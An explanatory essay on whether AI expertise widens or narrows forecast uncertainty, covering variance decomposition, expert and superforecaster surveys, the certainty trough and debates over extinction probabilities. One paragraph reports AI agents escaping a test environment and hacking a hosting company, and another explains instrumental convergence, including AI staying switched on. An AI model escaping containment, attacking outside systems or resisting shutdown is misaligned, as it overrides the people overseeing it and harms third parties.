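# Does uncertainty about AI outcomes widen or narrow as people gain expertise?

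## What it means for uncertainty to widen or narrow

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) cover how capable AI systems will become, how widely people will use them, and how they will affect jobs, economic growth and human survival. Researchers have collected such forecasts from specialists for more than a decade, and the specialists still disagree. In many fields, specialists guess within a narrower range than newcomers. Whether expertise also narrows uncertainty about AI depends partly on what "uncertainty" means, because the word can refer to one person's doubt or to disagreement between people. Learning can reduce one while the other grows.

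Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. According to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the risks, and he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction in the coming decades at 10% to 20%, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an account by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 of his October 2026 interview with the Guardian. Hinton also joined 400 scientists that month in calling for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

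Hinton and LeCun have both commented on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton described this as something people had dismissed as fantasy a few years earlier. LeCun told Forlini that the test environments were "leaky and horribly designed" and that such incidents are preventable. Both men know a lot about neural networks, so more of that knowledge would probably not bring their views closer. It is harder to tell how unsure each of them is, because LeCun gave no number and Hinton said his was meant to convey that the danger is serious and was not a prediction.

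### One person's doubt and a group's disagreement

Economists who study forecasting distinguish uncertainty from disagreement. In *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, Binder, McElroy and Sheng use "uncertainty" for the spread of one person's probability distribution over an outcome, and "disagreement" for how much expectations vary across forecasters. Surveys about AI allow the same distinction when they ask each person for a range as well as a best guess.

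*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first rounds of LEAP, a repeated survey of specialists, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and the public. Participants forecast what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. Each person gave a median, which they thought the outcome was as likely to exceed as to fall short of. They also gave a 25th percentile, with a one-in-four chance that the outcome would be lower, and a 75th percentile, with a one-in-four chance that it would be higher. The distance between these two percentiles is that person's stated range. Among the specialists, the middle value for the 25th percentile was 9% and the middle value for the 75th was 28%. These figures give only a rough idea of how wide a typical specialist's range was, because they may come from different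 people.

The spread of the specialists' medians shows how much they disagree on the same question. The interquartile range of those medians, which is the interval that holds the middle half of them, ran from 9% to 30%. This range is almost the same as the pair of typical percentiles, but it measures how far apart people's central forecasts are, regardless of how sure each person feels.

The total spread combines the two. Murphy and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each specialist's three numbers and averaged the curves into one pooled distribution, whose middle half ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. To see what goes into it, imagine picking a forecaster F at random and then drawing an outcome Y from that person's curve. The law of total variance splits the variance of Y exactly in two:

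Var(Y) = E(Var(Y | F)) + Var(E(Y | F))

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and E stands for an average. The first term is the average of the individual variances, and it measures how unsure people are individually. The second is the variance of the individual means, and it measures how much people disagree. For work hours in 2030, individual uncertainty made up 53% of the total variance and disagreement 47%.

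Individual doubt and disagreement both grow as the forecast reaches further ahead, but disagreement grows faster. The standard deviation of the pooled distribution (the square root of its variance) was 5.7 percentage points for 2025 and 22 for 2030, while the share of the variance due to individual doubt fell from 65% to 53%. Individual doubt therefore grew about twelvefold and disagreement about twentyfold, both measured as variance. These figures depend on the curves that the researchers fitted, and three numbers per person give little information about how that person sees the extremes, where a small change in the curve's shape can change the variance a lot. The pooled distribution also describes the range of opinion in the panel, and may not be the most accurate forecast that could be built from the panel's answers.

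Because the total has two parts, it can move in a direction that misdescribes what happened to the people. Take two forecasters, A and B, who each give a mean and a standard deviation for some percentage:

| | A | B | Average of variances | Variance of means | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 ± 5 | 30 ± 5 | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| Surer and further apart | 5 ± 3 | 35 ± 3 | 9 | 225 | 234 |
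| Less sure and in agreement | 20 ± 12 | 20 ± 12 | 144 | 0 | 144 |

Total variance rises in both of the later rows. In one, A and B have each become more confident and disagree more than before. In the other, they agree completely, but each is less certain than before. Someone who looked only at the pooled forecast would call both cases "more uncertain".

Disagreement among forecasters captures only part of their uncertainty. In the economic forecasts studied in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement*, overall uncertainty equals disagreement plus the variability that forecasters expect from future shocks that would affect all their forecasts. A panel may agree on next year's growth and still know that a recession would make all of them wrong. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable proxy for uncertainty when conditions are stable, though its reliability also depends on how far ahead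 the forecast looks. It is a poor proxy for AI forecasts that run to 2040 or 2100, through a period of fast change.

### Yes-or-no events

Extinction by a given date either happens or does not, so a single probability p is a complete forecast, with no separate range to state. If Y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, Y has mean p and variance p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p).

That quantity is largest at p = 50%, where it is 0.25. It is 0.16 at 20% and about 0.001 at 0.1%. So someone who forecasts 0.1% is far more certain than someone who forecasts 20%, because they are nearly sure the event will not happen. If LeCun's "at all" means well below 1%, he is more certain than Hinton, even though Hinton is the one warning of danger.

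For a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI will cause human extinction, the probability a person gives determines how uncertain they are. Moving from 0.1% to 20% raises both the perceived risk and the uncertainty. Above 50%, uncertainty falls as the perceived risk rises, so someone at 95% is as uncertain as someone at 5%, but much more worried. A claim that specialists are "more uncertain" about extinction than other people may therefore mean only that they give higher probabilities that are still below 50%.

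Hinton's "10% to 20%" is a range for the probability, not for the outcome. If a person thinks 10% and 20% are equally good answers, the chance they should act on is 15%, and the variance of the event is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, the same as for someone who says 15% flat. A wide range may still be informative, because the person giving it may be signalling that new evidence could easily shift their number. Surveys that ask for a single probability don't record this.

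### Percentage points and orders of magnitude

The size of a disagreement about a probability also depends on the scale. Suppose three people in one group give 5%, 20% and 50%, and three in another give 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. The first group spans 45 percentage points and the second spans less than one, so by that measure the second group is close to unanimous.

The answer reverses if we measure the spread in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The highest estimate is 10 times the lowest in the first group (one order of magnitude) and 100 times the lowest in the second (two). The law of total variance gives the same answer as percentage points here, because it works on the probabilities themselves. Disagreement makes up about 19% of the total variance in the first group and about 0.5% in the second.

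Each scale suits a different purpose. Expected loss is proportional to probability, so someone deciding how much to spend on a precaution should use percentage points. The logarithmic scale, on which each factor of ten is one step, comes closer to measuring how much evidence separates two people. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies a person's odds by a factor that measures how strongly the evidence points one way. Going from 5% to 50% takes a factor of 19, while going from 0.01% to 1% takes a factor of about 101. Moving someone from one end of the second group to the other would therefore take stronger evidence, even though the two ends look close together on a chart of percentage points.

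A group with low estimates will nearly always seem to agree more closely than a group with high ones when disagreement is measured in percentage points. The same problem affects forecasts of quantities. A range of 5% to 15% of work hours is half as wide as one of 10% to 30%, yet in both the top is three times the bottom. People who expect more from AI will therefore tend to give wider ranges in absolute terms, even if they are no more uncertain in relative terms. Any comparison of groups whose central forecasts differ needs to measure spread both as a difference and as a ratio. This is most important for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT), in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the likelihood of threats to humanity.

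### Why learning narrows a range on average and can widen it in a given case

The law of total variance also applies to one person over time, with evidence they have not yet seen taking the place of the randomly chosen forecaster. Their present variance equals the average variance they will have after seeing the evidence, plus the variance of their revised estimate. Since a variance cannot be negative, the average variance afterwards cannot exceed the present one. This holds for anyone who is coherent, meaning that their probabilities obey the rules of probability and they revise them by Bayes' rule.

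The guarantee covers only the average. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe and is waiting for the result of a major safety test. The result has a 10% chance of being alarming, which would raise their estimate to 32%, and a 90% chance of being reassuring, which would lower it to 2%. (These figures assume the test gives an alarming result in 64% of cases where catastrophe is coming and in about 7% of cases where it is not.) The weighted average of the two possible estimates is 0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2% = 5%. It has to equal the present estimate, because a person who expected to become more worried on average should be more worried already.

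Before the test, the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. After a reassuring result it would be 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, and after an alarming one 0.32 × 0.68 = 0.2176. The expected variance is 0.1 × 0.2176 + 0.9 × 0.0196, or about 0.039, so the person expects the test to reduce their uncertainty. By the law of total variance, the reduction of about 0.008 equals the variance of the two possible estimates around 5%. But if the result is alarming, the variance rises to about 0.218, more than four times its starting value, and the person is much less sure what will happen despite having learned a great deal.

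The average here is taken over possible results, not over people. If a thousand readers start with the same view and see the same alarming result, they can all become more uncertain without making a mistake. So a finding that well-informed people widened their forecasts in some period does not by itself show that learning about AI generally widens forecasts, since they may all have seen the same surprising news.

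Whether evidence can widen a person's range of estimates depends on the shape of their beliefs. If someone's estimate of a length follows a bell curve, and they measure it with a ruler whose errors follow a known bell curve, their range narrows whatever the measurement is. The range can widen when a person mostly expects one kind of future but gives a small chance to another that is much less certain. Many AI forecasts have that form. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to forecast US growth, both overall and in a scenario of rapid progress in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists gave that scenario a 14% chance on average. Their pooled forecast of growth by 2030 had a standard deviation of 1.49 percentage points overall and 1.98 in the rapid scenario, an increase of a third.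 Ruling out the rapid scenario would have lowered the overall standard deviation by 9%, to 1.36. On these numbers, economists would become less certain about growth if they learned that rapid progress had arrived, and slightly more certain if they got the likelier news that it had not.

### Who the groups are, and what a comparison between them can show

The surveys sort people into groups by job or track record, and "expert" covers several kinds of knowledge.

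| Group | What its members know or have shown | Murphy and colleagues | Karger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | AI research, mostly in universities | 76 | none |
| AI industry staff | Building or applying leading AI models | 76 | 27 |
| Economists | Growth, labour markets, the effects of technology | 68 | 69 |
| AI policy researchers | Regulation and governance, mostly at think tanks | 119 | 25 |
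| Superforecasters | Accuracy in past tournaments, mainly on geopolitics | 60 | 38 |
| General public | No special knowledge required | 1,400 | 401 |

The boundaries between expert groups are loose. Murphy and colleagues classify people by their current main employer, so a much-cited academic who moves to an AI company counts as industry. The industry group has a higher median citation count than the computer scientists (9,100 versus 7,100), though citation counts are available for only 59% of the industry group. Karger and colleagues usually merge industry and policy staff under the label "AI experts", which excludes economists in their results. Neither survey treats specialists in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, as a separate group. Safety specialists matter more in research on extinction risk, such as a study in which the Forecasting Research Institute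 brought together 22 domain experts and generalist forecasters who disagreed about that risk.

Superforecasters earned the name on questions that resolved soon enough to be scored. Most were in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. That record is evidence of good judgement under uncertainty, but much weaker evidence that they can forecast AI in 2050. The "public" in LEAP is also unusual, because it consists largely of people who had put sustained effort into earlier studies.

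If one of these groups gives wider ranges than another, its knowledge may not be the reason, because the groups differed before anyone learned anything. Someone who already thinks AI will change everything has more reason to make a career of it than someone who thinks it is a fad. Views may also affect who answers a survey. Murphy and colleagues found ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, among 28% of the specialists who responded and 14% of those they had invited. Weighting the answers to correct for this left the overall results much the same, but we can't learn from weighting what a specialist would have said without the training. The groups also put different amounts of time into each survey, with a median of 90 minutes for superforecasters, 44 for specialists and 29 for members of the public.

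Surveying the same people twice addresses the question more directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 specialists and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040, then rated it again nine months later. They used a ten-level scale on which level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The specialists' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the two groups roughly halved. Among all participants, 15% raised their rating by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

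A single survey in either year would have shown a gap but not how forecasts changed. The repeated survey can't establish what caused the change, because AI also advanced during those nine months and everyone on the panel could see it. To isolate the effect of learning, a researcher has to give information to some people, withhold it from similar people, and compare how much each group's forecasts change.

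## Four views of what expertise does to uncertainty

Most arguments about whose AI forecasts to believe rest on a view of what expertise does, rather than on experiments that test it. Some people think knowledge brings forecasters closer together, while others think it shows them more ways they could be wrong. A third group thinks a person's general outlook matters more than what they know about AI, and a fourth thinks nobody knows anything that bears on human extinction. Hardly anyone states their view in full, so readers have to infer part of each from what its holders wrote.

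### Disagreement as a lack of familiarity

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe.) Those who knew least about AI safety research were the least worried. Field infers that scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity" with that research than from disagreement with its premises.

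One idea in the survey, "instrumental convergence", shows how this could work. It is the claim that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Someone who has never met the idea may think "we can always turn it off" settles the matter, while someone who has met it would need a reason to reject the claim before agreeing. The two can give very different probabilities simply because only one of them has considered the argument. Field also cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who notes that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert. Similarly, a person can be very good at building AI and know little about how it might go wrong.

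Field does not say that safety specialists deserve the most weight. That would follow only if reading the research makes people worried, and worried people could easily be the ones who choose to read it. Most of the safety researchers in the survey came through a single fellowship, so they had chosen the subject before the survey. Field also gave participants a short text to read and found no clear effect on their opinions. The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could attribute their concern to unfamiliarity with the engineering. Field answers that they are thinking about future systems, which today's engineering may not describe well.

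Critics of the XPT have used a similar argument to explain why its superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% to extinction from AI, while its specialists gave 3%. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2023 blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, many participants "hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before", and even a smart person couldn't take them in during a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions. The post quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most. He met many superforecasters who suspected that recent progress was hype. One of them found it very mysterious how an AI could ever understand causality, but became more open to the possibility after McCluskey pointed to Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causation. The organisers had asked people to cover at least 15 of the tournament's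 59 questions, which left little time for such exchanges.

McCluskey's account also weakens the case for trusting the specialists. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, even among the people the tournament classed as experts. He dealt with only a small fraction of the 169 participants and may have been unlucky. But if the rest were similar, a difference in understanding of AI doesn't explain the gap between the groups, and the gap gives no reason to prefer the higher number. Ignorance of how fast AI was moving can't explain the whole gap either. When the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what humans can) would exist by 2070, their median estimate rose only to 1%.

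Closer agreement would not necessarily make people more certain, though. Suppose one person puts the probability of extinction at 1% and another at 20%, and the first reads the safety literature and moves to 20%. They now agree, but the average variance of their individual forecasts has risen from 0.085 to 0.16. If Field is right, teaching sceptics about AI risk would make them agree more with the specialists and be less sure of what will happen.

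### The certainty trough

The best-known argument that knowledge makes people less certain comes from the sociology of nuclear missiles. Donald MacKenzie studied how engineers and officials came to believe figures for missile accuracy, and published the results in 1990 as *Inventing Accuracy*. One might expect the people closest to a technology to trust it most and the ignorant to fear it. MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, calls this an oversimplification. The pattern he proposes has three parts:

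- People who produce the knowledge are quite uncertain about it, because they know which assumptions and repairs went into it.
- People who are committed to the programme and use its results, but do not produce them, are the most certain.
- People who are alienated from the programme, or committed to a rival one, are very uncertain again.

MacKenzie's "certainty trough" is named for the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work. He was writing about guidance systems, so the claim that AI specialists should be less certain than the people who rely on them extends his argument.

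*Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013) later found much the same pattern in epidemic modelling. It drew on 24 interviews with scientists, officials and advisers, along with reports and papers, mostly about Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. Modellers knew many ways their models could be wrong and worried that they would lose influence if they said so. One official, by contrast, spent little time on how uncertain the parameters were and assumed that scientists had checked the model before it arrived. The government's chief scientific adviser told a parliamentary inquiry that the models' predictions had matched the epidemic well. A later review noted that new infections had peaked by 21 March, before the start of the stricter culling that the models supported. Some officials did not fit the pattern, because they wanted to know more about the uncertainties than the modellers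 were telling them.

In *The core of the matter*, Darch (2022) applied the trough to scientists who study microbes beneath the seafloor and need to know whether drilling has contaminated their samples. Researchers who had never sailed on a drilling expedition mostly trusted the samples. Those who had sailed were warier, and those who had helped to organise expeditions were the wariest. Darch points out that a wary, experienced researcher may throw away a good sample. So even where the trough exists, the most experienced people are not necessarily better calibrated, because they may have gone from trusting too much to trusting too little.

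Climate modelling provides both a quotation supporting this view and the main challenge to it. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype*, the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe says, "The more you know about models, the less you trust them". She still relies on them, partly because scientists can check them against past climates, a test nobody can run on a forecast of AI in 2100. Lahsen (2005), in *Seductive Simulations?*, observed and interviewed climate modellers and found that they were sometimes worse than users at seeing their models' shortcomings. She also found it hard to separate producers from users, since many groups build parts of the same model. Modellers put years into their models and may grow attached to them, and AI researchers could be similarly attached to their systems or theories of risk.

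A coherent person can't expect evidence to increase their variance on average, so it is puzzling that expertise could regularly make people less certain. The most likely explanation is that beginners start out too certain because they leave out possibilities they haven't thought of. Suppose a newcomer knows one way of forecasting some quantity, and it gives 10 with a standard deviation of 3. A specialist knows three methods that seem equally good, which give 5, 10 and 25, each with a standard deviation of 3. The specialist's variance is 9 from within the methods plus about 72 from the differences between them, which makes the standard deviation about 9, three times the newcomer's. The newcomer would have given the same range if they had known about the other two methods. On this account, expertise widens ranges by correcting an error, so people who already allow for what they don't know should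 see no such widening.

A person's place in the trough depends on which knowledge is relevant to the question. An engineer at an AI company is close to the production of AI models but may only be a user of research on how technology affects wages. The same engineer could therefore be uncertain about the models and confident about wages. If the builders of AI and the alienated outsiders are both uncertain, a survey that compares only specialists with the general public might find similar ranges in both groups and miss the confident people in between, who might be investors, officials or journalists.

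Christley and colleagues also found that the same scientist can express different amounts of uncertainty to different audiences. In one scientific paper, modellers wrote that their simulation could often predict exactly which farms would become infected. The next year, one of them co-wrote a report for a government department which concluded that results for single farms were too uncertain to be of much use. Likewise, if an AI specialist gives a narrow range in an interview and a wide one in a survey, neither is obviously their real view.

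### Outlook, selection and track records

A third view is that learning about AI may shift a person's best guess, but does little to change how wide a range of outcomes they consider plausible or how much people disagree. Both depend on the general outlook people had before they learned anything about AI, and on who chooses to enter the field. If so, it makes sense to trust people with a record of accuracy, or a pooled forecast, over the people who know the most. Several people have made parts of this argument, but nobody seems to have made the whole argument in this form.

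The part about accuracy comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who later helped to organise the XPT. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They did little better in their own fields than outside them, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that a recent trend would continue. They did better than undergraduates, so some knowledge helped, but additional knowledge soon added little. Style of thinking made more difference. People who explained everything with one big idea did worse than people who drew on many, and they did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own speciality. That last result gives some reason for caution about relying on specialists to forecast AI in 2100, although Tetlock's questions, like those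 on which superforecasters earned their name, resolved much sooner.

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, thinks there is significant evidence that differences in worldview explain part of the disagreement about AI. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he says that people in the XPT who gave a high probability to one kind of disaster tended to give high probabilities to others. Knowledge of neural networks would not obviously make anyone more worried about a pandemic, so Karger suggests that a belief about how fragile or resilient the world is may influence how people judge both risks.

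Karger is more cautious about which group to trust than Tetlock's results might suggest. He says superforecasters may know too little about the subject, experts may be biased towards seeing high risks, and both groups could be wrong. He also says researchers don't yet know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events. In favor of people with a forecasting record, he claims only that in the government-funded tournaments that followed Tetlock's book, ordinary people's forecasts were as accurate as experts' in some domains, or perhaps more so.

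The remaining part is selection. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to make a career of it, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) add, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that their colleagues then keep reinforcing the belief. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 students put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and the other 100 put it at 20%. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second go into AI safety, the field gains 9 people who say 1% and 20 who say 20%. Selection alone has then raised the average estimate from 2.9% among the students to 14% in the field, and more than doubled the variance, before anyone has learned anything. Different entry rates could instead produce a field whose members nearly all agree.

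Forecasters are also a selected group. Narayanan and Kapoor think people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting, since the forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism. If so, even superforecasters' low estimates of that risk could be too high.

Selection also limits what pooling can do. Suppose each forecaster's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ. The average of n forecasts then has an error variance of

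ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

When the errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging 100 people cuts the error variance to a hundredth of one person's. When ρ is 0.6, the variance falls only to about 60% of one person's, and adding more people hardly lowers it further. A disease modeller interviewed by Christley and colleagues said that models may likewise all share the same inaccuracy and so give too narrow a range of predictions. Pooling forecasts therefore helps when people are wrong in different ways, but it may be little better than asking one person if most of them entered the field with the same outlook.

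### The case against using extinction probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that anyone has relevant expertise about extinction from AI that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. They call forecasts of extinction "far too unreliable to be useful for policy". They don't object to these forecasts as an academic exercise, but they are concerned about governments relying on them, because governments owe the public an explanation when they restrict what people may do. If a forecaster can't justify a probability to a sceptic, they argue, a government that acts on it can't justify the policy either.

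Narayanan and Kapoor think there are only three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count how often similar events have happened, as car insurers do. Forecasters have compared AI to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but they think none of these is evidence about whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second is to calculate the probability from a theory. Scientists can work out how often large asteroids hit the Earth from how often small ones do, and use physics to estimate the damage, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

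That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good record gives a sceptic almost no reason to trust that judgement about very small probabilities. In their thought experiment, forecasters F and G answer two different sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability, and G does too, except that G gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. G is therefore wrong on only one question in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion questions to be 95% sure that F gets the better Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome. With the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, it would take about a hundred million.

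These numbers are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions, so luck can hide the small difference in their skill. Entrants in a tournament answer the same questions, so most of the luck cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if all of them had true probabilities below 1%. Someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million would be even easier to catch. If 300 independent events each had a 1% chance, there would be only about a 5% chance that none happened, so 300 non-events in a row would count against the forecaster. It is harder to find a few hundred rare events similar enough to extinction from AI that skill at forecasting them would carry over. The argument about records therefore depends heavily on the argument that nothing similar has happened before.

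Narayanan and Kapoor think people can usefully forecast AI's results on specific tests or its economic effects, and that success with such milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting further ones. If a government must use extinction probabilities, they would prefer it to use estimates from forecasting experts rather than AI experts. They also warn that the range of published estimates may narrow over time without anyone having learned more. With little evidence to go on, forecasters may start from the published medians of earlier tournaments and make only small changes.

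Defenders of numerical forecasts reply that governments have to judge the probability of extinction, whether or not they do so openly. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people who debate AI policy already assume the risks are big enough to matter, but rarely say how big. If experts and accurate forecasters give explicit numbers, anyone can say whether they are more or less worried than they are, and why. He compares this with inflation expectations, which economists have collected for decades. The comparison shows why a record of forecasts is useful, but it does little to show that extinction forecasts are accurate, because they can't be scored, whereas inflation figures come out every month.

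A stronger reply is that describing a risk in words still requires a guess about its probability. A government that calls a risk "negligible" has made a forecast, and readers may take the word to mean anything from one in a hundred to one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. One reader objected in the comments that if forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident of that either, and that governments should also ask whether a policy would still be good if the risk turned out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates" and helpful even if the risk is negligible. But someone has to decide how wide that range should be, because a policy that suits any risk from 0% to 1% may be far too weak if the risk is 20%.

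In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom, so they don't have to rule out high estimates themselves. This is a position about legitimacy, so better forecasting data would not refute it. Karger partly agrees. He accepts that a policymaker can't easily rely on an unexplained number from strangers online, and can more easily use an analyst's account of the mechanisms. But he thinks the numbers are still worth having, because without them it is hard to tell how much two people disagree.

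### Where the views part

The views imply different measurable results. Most entries in this table are inferences, because the people who hold these views did not set out to predict survey results.

| | Familiarity reduces disagreement | Certainty trough | Outlook and selection | No relevant expertise on extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width of stated ranges | Specialists may give narrower ranges for quantities | Builders give wide ranges and committed users narrow ones | Similar across groups, once central forecasts are allowed for | Nobody can justify a narrow range |
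| Disagreement within a group | Smaller among people who know the arguments | No clear expectation | Large among equally informed people, unless the field selects for one outlook | Large, unless people copy published estimates |
| Effect of learning | Sceptics move towards the specialists | Ranges widen, mostly among people who were too sure | Best guesses may move, but people stay apart | No reliable change |
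| Effect of debate | Groups converge if they have enough time | Both sides become less sure | Groups barely converge | Groups barely converge, or converge through groupthink |
| Record so far | Specialists are more accurate | Outcomes fall outside committed users' ranges most often | Proven forecasters and pooled forecasts do best | Records show skill on milestones only |

Some results would fit several explanations. If specialists agreed closely, it could be because they know the arguments, because the field attracts like-minded people, or because they have all read the same published median. Randomly assigning information removes selection, though an hour of reading is a poor substitute for ten years in a field. Debate makes people somewhat more familiar with the subject. Karger reports very little convergence among 22 people who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and sees no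 evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement. That is hard to reconcile with unfamiliarity as the main cause of disagreement, but it fits both conflicting outlooks and a lack of evidence that could change anyone's mind.

The record so far can only partly separate those two explanations. Forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be checked every year to see whether specialists, superforecasters or pooled forecasts were closest, and whose ranges were too narrow. If the same people keep doing well, someone who trusts track records will also want to give more weight to their views on extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that an accurate election forecaster who announces an alien landing without evidence should not change anyone's mind about aliens. How much weight a good record deserves depends on how closely extinction resembles the things those forecasters got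 right.

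## Who gives wider ranges for AI progress and its economic effects

LEAP and the survey of AI's economic effects by Karger and colleagues each asked specialists and the public the same questions, and specialists were not clearly surer in either. Individual specialists were mostly about as sure as other people or somewhat less sure. The groups often differed more in how much their members disagreed with one another than in how unsure each member was. The size and sometimes the direction of these differences depend on the question and the scale.

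### Why a share is not a width

Murphy and colleagues launched LEAP in June 2025 and plan to run monthly surveys for at least three years. Their first results cover three surveys and 339 specialists in all. Each survey has five or six questions, with background information, past figures where they exist, and rules for deciding the correct answer.

A range in LEAP runs from a person's 25th to their 75th percentile, so they should expect the outcome to fall inside it half the time. Participants can win prizes for accuracy, and the scoring rules give them their best expected score when they report what they believe. Someone who narrows a range to sound knowledgeable, or widens it to sound modest, therefore lowers their expected prize. The incentive is probably weaker for questions about 2040, which nobody can score for years.

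Across all the questions that asked for a range, individual uncertainty made up 49% of the total variance among specialists, and disagreement made up the other 51%. Among the public, individual uncertainty made up only 37%. It is tempting to conclude that specialists are less sure of themselves than the public, but the percentages alone don't show that. Suppose the specialists' total variance is 100. Very different publics would all have an individual share of 37%:

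| | Individual uncertainty | Disagreement | Individual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 49 | 51 | 49% |
| Public that is equally unsure but more divided | 49 | 83 | 37% |
| Public that is surer and equally divided | 30 | 51 | 37% |
| Public that is less sure and far more divided | 98 | 167 | 37% |

A typical member of the public is more certain than a typical specialist in only one of these cases. We need the ranges themselves to tell which case is closest to the truth.

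### Self-driving taxis in 2030

In one LEAP question, participants forecast what percentage of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 will use vehicles that can drive without human help, at least within a limited area. The figure at the end of 2024 was 0.27%. For each group, the first range in the table below runs from the median 25th percentile to the median 75th percentile, and the second covers the middle half of the central forecasts.

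| | Specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median central forecast | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| **Typical stated range** | 8–35% | 4–20% | 5–20% |
| Width in percentage points | 27 | 16 | 15 |
| Top divided by bottom | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| **Middle half of central forecasts** | 10–40% | 3–25% | 5–29% |
| Width in percentage points | 30 | 22 | 24 |
| Top divided by bottom | 4.0 | 8.3 | 5.8 |
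| **Individual share of variance** | 53% | 52% | 34% |

In percentage points, specialists give the widest ranges and disagree most with one another. But they also expect far more self-driving trips than the other groups do, and higher forecasts tend to increase both measures in points. Specialists disagree least when the spread is measured as a ratio. The top of the middle half of their forecasts is four times the bottom, compared with about six times for the public and eight for superforecasters.

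A forecast of 40% can only grow by a factor of 2.5 before it reaches 100%. This ceiling limits the specialists' ratios more than the other groups' and could make specialists look more united than they are. Odds (the chance of something divided by the chance of its opposite) have no ceiling. Specialists still disagree least when each percentage is treated as a chance and converted to odds. The odds at the top of the middle half of their forecasts are 6.0 times those at the bottom, compared with 7.8 times for the public and 10.8 times for superforecasters.

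The order of the stated ranges is less stable. Specialists gave the widest range in percentage points, superforecasters gave the widest as a ratio, and the two groups' ranges are nearly equal in odds (factors of 6.2 and 6.0). The public's range is the narrowest on all three scales, with a factor of 4.8 in odds. This is some evidence that ordinary people are surer than specialists on this question, but it rests on a few round numbers. If the public's median 75th percentile had been 25% instead of 20%, its range would have been as wide as the superforecasters' as a ratio and wider than theirs in percentage points.

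Superforecasters and the public gave ranges of similar width in points, but individual uncertainty makes up 52% of the variance for superforecasters and 34% for the public. The most likely reason is that some members of the public gave central forecasts far above everyone else's. A few such forecasts hardly change the quartiles, but they add a lot to the variance because it squares each distance from the mean. The public's low share of individual uncertainty may therefore be due as much to these extreme forecasts as to narrow ranges.

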